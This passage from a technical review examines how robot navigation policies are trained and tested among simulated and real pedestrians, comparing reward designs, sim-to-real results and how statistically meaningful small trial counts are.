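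In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026) ran a better-controlled test. They trained two existing designs, AttnGraph and MultiSoc, among 15 simulated people and changed only one term in the reward between versions. Every version earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for a collision.

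The new term starts from a cost that depends on the distance d to a person:

φ(d) = Σ A_k · exp(−(d − μ_k)² / 2σ_k²)

The four parts of the sum stand for Hall's zones. Their centres μ lie at 0, 0.45, 1.0 and 2.6 m, and their weights A fall from 0.50 for the intimate zone to 0.05 for the public one. With the published widths σ, the cost is 0.62 at the person's own position, 0.42 at 0.45 m, 0.22 at 1 m and 0.06 at 2 m. Costs from several people add up, under a cap of 1. At each step the simulator averages the cost over the floor around the robot, with more weight on nearby floor, to get C_t. The robot then receives

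r_t = −15 · (C_t − C_{t−1})

so it loses reward when the average rises and regains it when the average falls.

Under this formula, the robot loses reward as it approaches people and regains it as it leaves, so the gains and losses nearly cancel over a whole encounter. Discounting makes a reward count 1% less for each step it is delayed, which leaves a difference of about 0.15 · C_t per step. The formula also averages over a wide area, with a spread of 3.3 m, so the contributions of a person 0.3 m away and a person 1 m away differ by only about 5%. The reward therefore mainly discourages the robot from going where several people are within a few metres. This agrees with the paths Soualhi's group shows, in which the robot takes wide arcs around the edge of the crowd.

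The arrows in this table run from the version without the new term to the version with it.

| Design and setting | Success rate | Collision rate | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGraph, crossing crowd | 83% → 87% | 13% → 12% | 0.48 → 0.65 m |
| AttnGraph, corridor | 72% → 74% | 27% → 23% | 0.16 → 0.67 m |
| MultiSoc, crossing crowd | 88% → 89% | 11% → 10% | 0.48 → 0.58 m |
| MultiSoc, corridor | 60% → 80% | 38% → 20% | 0.19 → 0.71 m |

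The robot keeps farther from people in every case, although the distances come only from successful runs. Collisions fall sharply in just one case, MultiSoc in the corridor. The form of the penalty also matters. In the corridor, an older reward based on distance raised AttnGraph's collision rate from 27% to 31%, and another based on closing speed raised it to 37%. Soualhi and colleagues argue that penalties that apply only past a threshold give the policy too little to learn from, which could also help explain Li's result.

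All these versions, including the ones without the new term, were trained among people, so the experiment shows that a better reward helps once people are present, but not what their presence contributes. The robot also receives people's positions directly instead of working from images, and it can immediately move in any direction. The people followed the ORCA avoidance rule in both training and testing. Soualhi's group cites earlier work suggesting that such policies are reasonably robust to the choice of simulator, but its own tests vary the number of people, not the rule that moves them.

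### Predicting where people will walk

In their work on Social-HM3D, Gong and colleagues went after the lack of prediction itself. Their policy, Falcon, receives a depth image and the goal's coordinates at each step. A network condenses everything the robot has seen so far into a list of numbers, and the policy chooses its action from that list. During training, three additional networks use the same list to estimate how many people are in the scene, where each one is, and where each will be over the next several steps. The simulator supplies the true answers, and the forecasting error is the average squared distance between predicted and true positions:

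L = (1/n) · Σ |p̂ᵢ(k) − pᵢ(k)|²

Here i runs over the people, k over the future steps, and n is the number of terms. Training lowers this error together with the policy's own loss, which pushes the robot's memory to include how people are moving. After training, the robot runs without the extra networks. During training, the forecasting network also receives people's true current positions, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the robot's memory contained those positions.

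Falcon's reward includes three penalties. The robot loses a fixed amount for each collision. It loses an amount proportional to exp(−d) for each person at a distance d below 2 m, which makes the loss at 0.5 m about 1.6 times the loss at 1 m. It also loses reward for getting in the way of where somebody is about to walk:

penalty = Σ β / (k − t + 1)

The sum covers the future steps k at which the robot's path and a person's path come within 5 cm of each other. A conflict one step ahead counts β/2, and one four steps ahead counts β/5. The two bodies touch when their centres are 55 cm apart, so this penalty covers only encounters in which the centres would nearly coincide. Discouraging all other collisions is left to the other two penalties.

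Falcon started from a policy already trained to reach coordinates and then trained for 10 million steps among people. It reached its goal in 55% of episodes, the best result in the comparison, and its personal-space compliance was about 90% at a threshold of 1 m. The other learned policy had similar extra tasks, but they covered only people's current distance and direction. Falcon's lead suggests that predicting people's movements helps. Both policies trained among people, so the comparison doesn't show how either would have done without them.

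Gong's group also tested Falcon, without further training, in 72 buildings from Matterport3D. The buildings were new to Falcon, but the simulated people followed the same rules as in training. A forecaster trained on these people can learn those rules, but no one has tested whether it could predict the movements of someone who stops halfway down a corridor to answer a phone.

### Empty scenes first, crowds second

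A later paper from the same laboratory adds people only after the policy can already navigate. Gong, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *FLUX*, began with NavDP, one of the policies in the SONG tests, and trained it further on 3,000 expert routes through empty Gibson scans. The policy draws a whole path at a time. It starts from a random path τ₀ and moves it towards a sensible one. For an expert path τ₁, the training examples lie on the straight line between the two,

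τ_s = (1 − s) · τ₀ + s · τ₁, with s between 0 and 1

and the network learns the direction τ₁ − τ₀ from any point on that line. Different random starts lead to different paths. The robot generates 16 candidates, six small moves each, and another part of the network scores them and selects the best.

Generating several candidate paths helps around people. If the expert sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a network trained to output a single path may average the two and steer straight at the obstacle. The group's single-path version succeeded in 49.3% of crowd episodes, well below the success rates of the versions that generate several candidates.

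The second stage is reinforcement learning among 10 to 15 pedestrians. The robot gains 5 points for every metre of progress. At each step, it loses 0.5 points for every person within 0.45 m and up to 0.1 points for every person between 0.45 and 1.2 m away. Ten centimetres of progress therefore offsets the penalty for one step within 0.45 m of one person. The group chose these amounts so that avoiding people wouldn't stop the robot from making progress.

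| Training | Success in a crowd | Time within 1.2 m of a person | Area explored among people | Success without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavDP, the starting point | 59.3% | 5.5% | 93.7 m² | 77.8% |
| New path generator, empty scenes only | 62.8% | 5.8% | 106.4 m² | 80.4% |
| The same, then training among people | 64.0% | 4.4% | 128.7 m² | 80.9% |

The second training stage, which added simulated people, raised the success rate in crowded scenes by 1.2 percentage points. If that figure covers all 600 evaluation episodes, it amounts to about seven more successes, and the margin of error is about five points either way. Improving the path generator, with no people in the training scenes, raised the success rate by 3.5 points. The second stage probably had some effect, because the robot spent a quarter less time close to people and explored 21% more floor among them. But that stage also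 introduced reinforcement learning and a bonus for visiting new floor. Running it in empty scenes would show how much the people contributed.

Gong and colleagues take the half-point gain in tests without people as a sign that training with crowds also improves static navigation, but the gain is too small to support this. An episode ends in success, a timeout or the robot getting stuck, so a run can count as a success even if the robot brushed against somebody. The evaluation used new scenes but the same kind of pedestrian as in training, one who walks around a fixed triangle at 1.1 m/s and pauses at the corners.

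### Mixing real walks with simulation

Policies can also learn from recordings of real people, whose movements don't have to be simulated. *SocialNav* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines such recordings with other data to train a policy of the same name, which Huang's group later ran in SONG. Two million training examples come from videos that people filmed while walking through cities. Software reconstructs each scene in 3D and recovers the camera's path, which serves as a demonstration. Another 1.7 million examples come from simulated scenes and 340,000 from real robots. The rest, about three million, teach the policy's vision-language model to answer questions, explain navigation decisions, and mark where pedestrians may walk.

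The group added the sources one at a time and tested each version in nine scanned places with simulated pedestrians.

| Training data | Success rate | Share of distance on permitted ground |
|---|---|---|
| Real robots only | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| + video walks | 76.7% | 62.9% |
| + simulated routes | 82.2% | 69.8% |
| + reasoning and marked walkways | 84.4% | 78.2% |
| + reinforcement learning | 86.1% | 82.5% |

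The videos of real walks added 21 successes out of 180 episodes (20 in each place), the simulated routes added 10, and reinforcement learning added 3. The benefit of the real walks is fairly convincing, but the gain from reinforcement learning could easily be chance. Without the reasoning data, reinforcement learning made the policy slightly worse, at 80.0%.

Little of this improvement has to do with avoiding people. The right-hand column measures whether the robot keeps to pavements and crossings and off lawns and roads. Indoors, all free floor counts as permitted, so a robot could drive through a group of office workers and still score 100%. A run with up to two collisions can still count as a success. The main term in the reward is distance from forbidden ground.

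The simulated examples don't demonstrate avoidance either. The policy sees pedestrians in the simulated city, but it copies a planner that ignores them and computes each standard route as the shortest path along a marked network of walkways. The simulated data also include examples of recovery, which static expert routes lack. These start the robot to one side of the route, facing 45 to 90 degrees away from it, and show how to rejoin within 5 m. Recovery training could account for much of the 5.5-point gain, and it would work just as well in an empty scan.

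The people in the videos are real, but they were sharing the pavement with a pedestrian holding a camera, and they may give a robot more or less room. The simulated pedestrians in the test kept to their own routes whatever the robot did, so the benchmark can't show whether the policy learned anything from the videos about how people adjust to each other's movements.

### Training and testing on the same simulated people

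A policy that trains and tests with the same kind of simulated person can improve by learning patterns specific to that simulator. In HA-VLN 2.0, the people in the training and test buildings come from one pool of looped motions, and an agent could learn that somebody 2 m away will almost certainly stay there. In *FLUX*, pedestrians change direction mainly at the corners of their triangular paths. A policy can use these patterns in a building it has never seen, so researchers would have to hold out simulated people as well as buildings to guard against the problem.

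Few results show how an agent performs when the simulated people around it change. One is in *FLUX*, where Gong and colleagues ran Falcon in their own simulator without retraining it.

| Policy | Training | Success without people | Success in a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| DD-PPO | reinforcement learning in empty scans | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| Falcon | reinforcement learning among ORCA walkers | 40.0% | 13.8% |
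| NavDP | imitation in static scenes | 77.8% | 59.3% |

Falcon's success rate fell from 55% among the people it trained with to 13.8% among people in the new test. The new images, scenes and robot clearly contributed to the drop, since Falcon reached only 40% with nobody there. The drop therefore doesn't prove that Falcon had learned the habits of the people it trained with. Falcon did better than DD-PPO both with and without a crowd. NavDP, which had never trained with people, succeeded more than four times as often as Falcon among them. Basic navigation ability evidently mattered more here than training with pedestrians.

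SocialNav similarly succeeded in 86.1% of episodes on its developers' benchmark but in only 19% of SONG's easy episodes. The drop can't be attributed to the pedestrians because the two tests differ in many other ways, including how many collisions they allow. But it does show that the 86.1% isn't a general measure of how well the policy copes with people.

A cleaner experiment would train one design three times, in the same buildings and for the same number of steps: without people, with people of type A, and with people of type B. Write S(A, B) for the success rate after training with type A and testing with type B, and S(0, B) for training without people. The general benefit of having trained with people is then

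S(A, B) − S(0, B)

whereas most published results correspond at best to S(A, A) − S(0, A). Suppose the untrained-for crowd costs a policy dearly and S(0, A) and S(0, B) are both 30%, while S(A, A) is 50% and S(A, B) is 33%. Of the 20 points gained in the usual test, only 3 would carry over to a different crowd. Looped animations, ORCA walkers and social-force pedestrians already exist and move by different rules, so researchers could run this experiment without a robot or a single volunteer.

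## What trials on real robots show

Trials among real people supply R₁, which simulators and empty rooms cannot. These trials take a lot of work, so most are small, and the number of runs matters as much as the reported percentage.

### A quadruped among volunteers

Dong and colleagues tested two of their agents on a Unitree Go2-EDU, a four-legged robot with a colour-and-depth camera and a laser scanner. The robot followed written instructions in living rooms, offices, hallways and lobbies, three rooms of each type. Some runs took place in empty rooms and others among two to four volunteers who moved about freely.

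The better agent, HA-VLN-VL, came in two versions. One had trained in empty scans with ordinary instructions, and the other had trained among simulated people with the long instructions that mention them. Each arrow in the table points from the result in the empty room to the result in the occupied one.

| Room | Trained without people | Trained with simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Living room | 38% → 11% | 42% → 17% |
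| Office | 38% → 10% | 43% → 17% |
| Hallway | 47% → 17% | 49% → 20% |
| Lobby | 38% → 10% | 43% → 17% |
| All | 40% → 12% | 44% → 18% |

The paper is unclear about how many runs each table cell covers. The caption describes an average over 30 episodes across three rooms of a type, but the text mentions 30 trials in each room, or 90 in total. The percentages suggest 90, because one success rate is 38%, which matches 34 successes in 90 runs but is impossible with 30, where 11 successes give 37% and 12 give 40%. The overall figures average four types of room, so they are probably based on 360 runs per condition, or 120 if the caption is right.

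With real people present, the success rate of the agent trained without people fell by 28 percentage points. The drop is large on either count of the runs, with a 95% interval of 22 to 34 points for 360 runs and about 17 to 39 for 120. The agent lost 70% of its successes even though these volunteers, unlike simulated people on fixed loops, could step aside. Testing it only in empty rooms would have overstated its success rate around people more than threefold.

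The instructions may explain some of that. One instruction used when people were present directs the robot past a sofa to a dining table, then adds two sentences about somebody at the table who may stand up and walk away. If the instructions for the empty rooms omitted such sentences, the agent had more text to misread in the rooms with people.

Dong and colleagues illustrate three failures, in each of which the robot hit a volunteer who had moved suddenly. In a living room, a volunteer stood up and moved as the robot was heading for the dining area. In an office and in a hallway, a volunteer changed position. They also report that the robot often paused or gave way to people coming towards it, but had trouble in narrow passages and where several people converged.

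The way the robot captures images probably contributes to such collisions. HA-VLN-VL takes a full panorama as input at each step. A simulator can render the whole panorama for a single instant, but the Go2 has to turn on the spot to collect it. At 45 degrees per second, the limit for the robot in SONG, a full circle would take 8 seconds, long enough for a person walking at 1.0 m/s to cover 8 m. The oldest part of the panorama would then be 8 seconds old, and somebody now standing in the way may still have been sitting at the table when it was captured. Some of the pauses that look like courtesy could also be the robot turning to take its pictures.

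### Whether 18% is better than 12%

Dong and colleagues take the rise from 12% to 18% in occupied rooms as evidence that their human-aware training carries over to a real robot. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, each from n independent runs, the 95% interval for the difference is roughly

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 · √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

With 360 runs per version, the gain is 6 points with a margin of 5.2, so the interval runs from 0.8 to 11.2 points and just excludes zero. With 120 runs, the margin is 9.0 and the interval, −3 to 15, includes zero. Both calculations treat the runs as independent, although they took place in only 12 rooms. If one version happens to suit a particular room, that advantage affects all 30 of its runs there.

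An agent can also do better among people without getting better at handling them. HA-VLN-VL's success rate rose by 4 points even in the empty rooms, so the drop that people caused shrank only from 28 points to 26. Even with 360 runs per condition, the margin of error on that 2-point change is about 9 points. The training looks better in relative terms, since success rose by half among people and by a tenth without them.

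The weaker agent, HA-VLN-CMA-Base, provides better evidence. Its success rate among volunteers rose from 9% to 15%, while its rate in empty rooms fell from 26% to 25%. Across both agents and all four types of room, the version trained with simulated people did better among volunteers in all eight comparisons, so the training probably helps. Why it helps is unclear, because the training also added long instructions, and these accounted for nearly all of BEVBert's gain in simulation.

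### What twenty runs can settle

Huang and colleagues tested whether data from SONG, their photorealistic simulator, improves an existing policy. They fine-tuned NavDP on about 2,000 drives through SONG's scenes. Human operators steered some of the drives, and a planner that knew the exact position of every person and obstacle steered the rest. The group kept only the planner's successful runs. A Go2 robot then had to reach a point 7 m straight ahead while either one person or two people, one behind the other, walked towards it.

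| Setting | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 2 of 20 (10%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Two people | 1 of 20 (5%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

Success doubled in both settings, which the group takes as a sign that its data helps in the physical world. But if fine-tuning had no effect and the six successes with one person fell at random among the 40 runs, the two versions would still differ by at least two successes about 66% of the time. With two people there were three successes, which can't split evenly between two versions, so a difference of at least one was certain.

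Across all settings combined, successes rose from 3 in 40 runs to 6 in 40, a gain of 7.5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 14 points. This result is compatible with a useful improvement, no change or a small loss. The group would have needed about 200 runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 10% to 20%.

The low success rates are more informative. Even after fine-tuning, the robot failed in 34 of 40 attempts to cross 7 m of floor. But the trials had no matching runs without people, so it is unclear how many of those failures the walkers caused. In SONG, NavDP failed in 62.5% of episodes even without people present.

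### Imitating a driver among real pedestrians

Developers can train a policy on recordings of a robot driving among real people instead of simulating them. For *Ratatouille*, Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues (2025) recorded 11 hours of such driving on a university campus, much of it between classes, when 5 to 30 people were around the robot. A conventional controller kept the robot on a set path, and a human operator took over when necessary. The recordings include people on their phones and people who blocked the robot on purpose. In 73% of the data, the robot is simply following its path.

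The policy receives the path and the tracked positions of nearby people over the last 2.5 seconds, rather than camera images, so it gets their movement almost directly. The group trained a plain imitation policy and an improved one on the same recordings. For the improved policy, they added a mirror image of every scene, so that passing someone on the left also provided an example of passing on the right. They also periodically shifted the network's weights part of the way towards random values, which seems to keep the network able to learn. The improved policy predicts three actions at a time.

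Each policy then drove 24 test episodes among four to six people.

| Policy | Success rate | Collisions per metre |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 38% | 0.06 |
| Improved imitation | 79% | 0.01 |
| Imitation from an overhead image of the laser scan | 25% | 0.08 |

These percentages correspond to 9, 19 and 6 successes. The improved policy beat plain imitation by 42 points, with an interval of about 16 to 67 points, so 24 runs were enough to detect a difference this large but not to measure it precisely.

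Recordings of real people were evidently not enough by themselves. A policy trained by plain imitation on the same 11 hours still often drove head-on into people. It also had the shortest travel time, because after a collision the experimenters paused the run, let the person step away, and resumed. The improved policy's collisions were milder, often a slight clip while turning, but one collision per 100 m is still a high rate. At that rate, a robot that drove a kilometre a day through a crowd that dense would touch someone about ten times a day.

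Han and colleagues tested the same two policies in a simulator with ORCA walkers, a third of them with a much smaller safety margin to imitate distracted or provocative people. Over 108 episodes, plain imitation succeeded 28% of the time and the improved version 98%. The improved version also did better on the robot, but the simulator overstated its reliability, with 2 failures in 108 episodes against 5 in 24 on the robot.

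### One design trained in simulation and in a real room

In *DR-MPC*, an earlier paper from the same laboratory, Han, Thomas and colleagues (2024) compared simulated and real-world training directly. They trained a single design by reinforcement learning, once in simulation and once on a wheeled robot among up to four real people. The real-world training took 3.75 hours of driving spread over about 15 hours of work.

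So little driving was enough because the robot didn't start from random behaviour. A conventional controller already knew how to follow the path, and the policy learned when to depart from it:

action = α · (avoidance action) + (1 − α) · (path-following action)

At first α is close to 0, so the robot behaves almost exactly as it would under the conventional controller. In an unfamiliar situation, a simple rule predicts where people will be over the next two seconds if they keep walking at their current velocity. If the policy's action would bring the robot too close to somebody, the rule substitutes a safer one.

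Each version drove six loops past standing and walking people. An alert in the table means the robot came inside a safety margin, so a collision was likely but didn't necessarily occur.

| Version | Alerts about people, per loop | Alerts about the corridor's edge, per loop |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in simulation | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Trained in an adjusted simulation | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Trained on the real robot | 0.3 | 0.0 |
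| Hand-written rule | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Over six loops, the version trained in the ordinary simulation had 19 corridor alerts in total. The version trained in a simulation with sensor delays, limits on acceleration and a limited detection range had 9, and the version trained on the robot had none. Han and colleagues attribute the first version's poor steering to delays, and the drop in alerts after adding delays and limits to the simulation supports that explanation.

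The alerts about people total 3, 4 and 2, and differences that small could easily be chance. The advantage of real-world training in these tests came mainly from timing and movement, though the group may be right in arguing that simulated pedestrians are a poor substitute for real ones. The people involved also knew the robot, and none of them stopped to look at it or blocked its way.

### Planners that know where everybody is

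A larger set of trials shows how well robots can navigate when they don't have to locate people themselves. In *RESONATE*, Trepella, Ostuni and colleagues (2026) ran eight hand-designed planners through eight situations, five times each, for 320 runs. Ten motion-capture cameras tracked the robot and the participants, who wore reflective markers around their necks, and supplied everyone's position to the planners. The space measured 4 by 5 m, and the robot drove at up to 0.6 m/s.

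The robot reached its goal without a collision in 278 runs, or 87%. Of the 42 failures, 24 were timeouts, 8 were collisions with the surroundings, 7 were collisions with a person and 3 were faults in the navigation software. Stopping for too long was over three times as common as hitting a person. In the hardest situation, the robot had to turn into a narrow passage as a person came out of it. One cautious planner failed four of its five runs there because the robot stopped in the corner just as the person appeared, which looks like the freezing robot problem.

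In seven of the situations, participants treated the robot as another person and changed course only to avoid a collision. In the eighth, someone deliberately kept blocking its way from about half a metre away. The robot still reached its goal in 37 of those 40 runs.

These trials show that a small robot can usually get past a few real people when it knows where they are. They aren't a fair comparison with Dong's quadruped, which had to understand instructions and find people through its own sensors. The trials include no learned policies. Trepella and colleagues had planned to include some, but most of those they considered generalised poorly to the real world, and a popular one could make only one decision every two seconds on the robot's computer.

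The participants also rated each run, which helps check the distance scores. At the narrow passage, the planner that stopped in the corner stayed farthest from people, averaging 0.83 m at the closest approach, but got the lowest overall rating, 2.4 out of 5. A planner that passed within 0.50 m got the highest, 3.9. Trepella's group concludes that people care about more than distance. The sample was narrow, though, with 30 volunteers aged 20 to 40, three quarters of them men and most with some experience of robots.

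### How many clean encounters a safety claim needs

One of Trepella's planners succeeded in all 40 of its runs, so it never hit anyone. That doesn't make its collision rate zero. If every run carries the same probability p of a collision, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

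The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. For 40 clean runs, the limit is 3/40, or 7.5% per run. Each run involved one to three people, for a total of 75 per planner. If passing each person counts as a separate encounter, the limit is 3/75, or 4% per encounter.

| Collision rate to rule out | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
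| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

An office robot that passes 200 people a day and hits one in every 1,000 would hit somebody every five days on average. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 150 days without a collision. One collision during the test raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and two raise it to 6.3. Strictly speaking, retraining the policy resets the count, because the earlier encounters were with a different policy.

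The rule also assumes that the test encounters resemble those the robot will have later. Three thousand collision-free passes by adult volunteers in a corridor don't establish an upper limit on how often the robot will hit toddlers, and running the test longer with the same volunteers wouldn't change that.

Pavement delivery robots pass far more people than any laboratory robot, and some have injured pedestrians. These robots are not known to be trained in static scans, so the injuries aren't evidence about navigation policies that are. Incident reports also don't include the number of people the robots passed, so they can't be used to calculate an injury rate.

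### The four conditions, filled in as far as possible

HA-VLN-VL has results for three of the four conditions. The arrows point from the version trained without people to the one trained with them.

| | No people | People present |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | none in the main tables | 6% → 14% |
| Physical robot | 40% → 44% | 12% → 18% |

Both versions did better among real people than among simulated ones, by 6 and 4 points, so the measured sim-to-real gap with people is negative. These results don't show that the simulator is harder than reality, because the robot's routes were not copies of the simulated ones and the volunteers could make room for the robot. Because S₀ is missing, it is also impossible to calculate whether people widened or narrowed the gap.

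The other trials leave different conditions empty.

| Policy | S₀ | S₁ | R₀ | R₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA-VLN-CMA-Base, trained without people | – | 3% | 26% | 9% |
| HA-VLN-VL, trained without people | – | 6% | 40% | 12% |
| HA-VLN-CMA-Base, trained with people | – | 7% | 25% | 15% |
| HA-VLN-VL, trained with people | – | 14% | 44% | 18% |
| NavDP before fine-tuning | 37.5% | 12.5% | – | 10% with one person, 5% with two |
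| Plain imitation | – | 28% | – | 38% |
| Improved imitation | – | 98% | – | 79% |

No row is complete, but Dong's four rows allow a rough test of whether simulated people help to rank policies. The four versions rank in the same order in the simulation with people as in the occupied rooms, but the order in the empty rooms is different. HA-VLN-VL trained without people scored 40% in the empty rooms, and HA-VLN-CMA-Base trained with people scored 25%. Among volunteers, they scored 12% and 15%.

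That pattern is what we would expect if simulated people capture something that an empty room leaves out. The evidence is weak, though. The 3-point difference between those two versions has a margin of error of about 5 points, even with 360 runs each, and four items in random order would match a given order one time in 24. Kadian's correlation coefficient between the simulated and real scores among people is 0.94, but with only four data points, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to almost 1.
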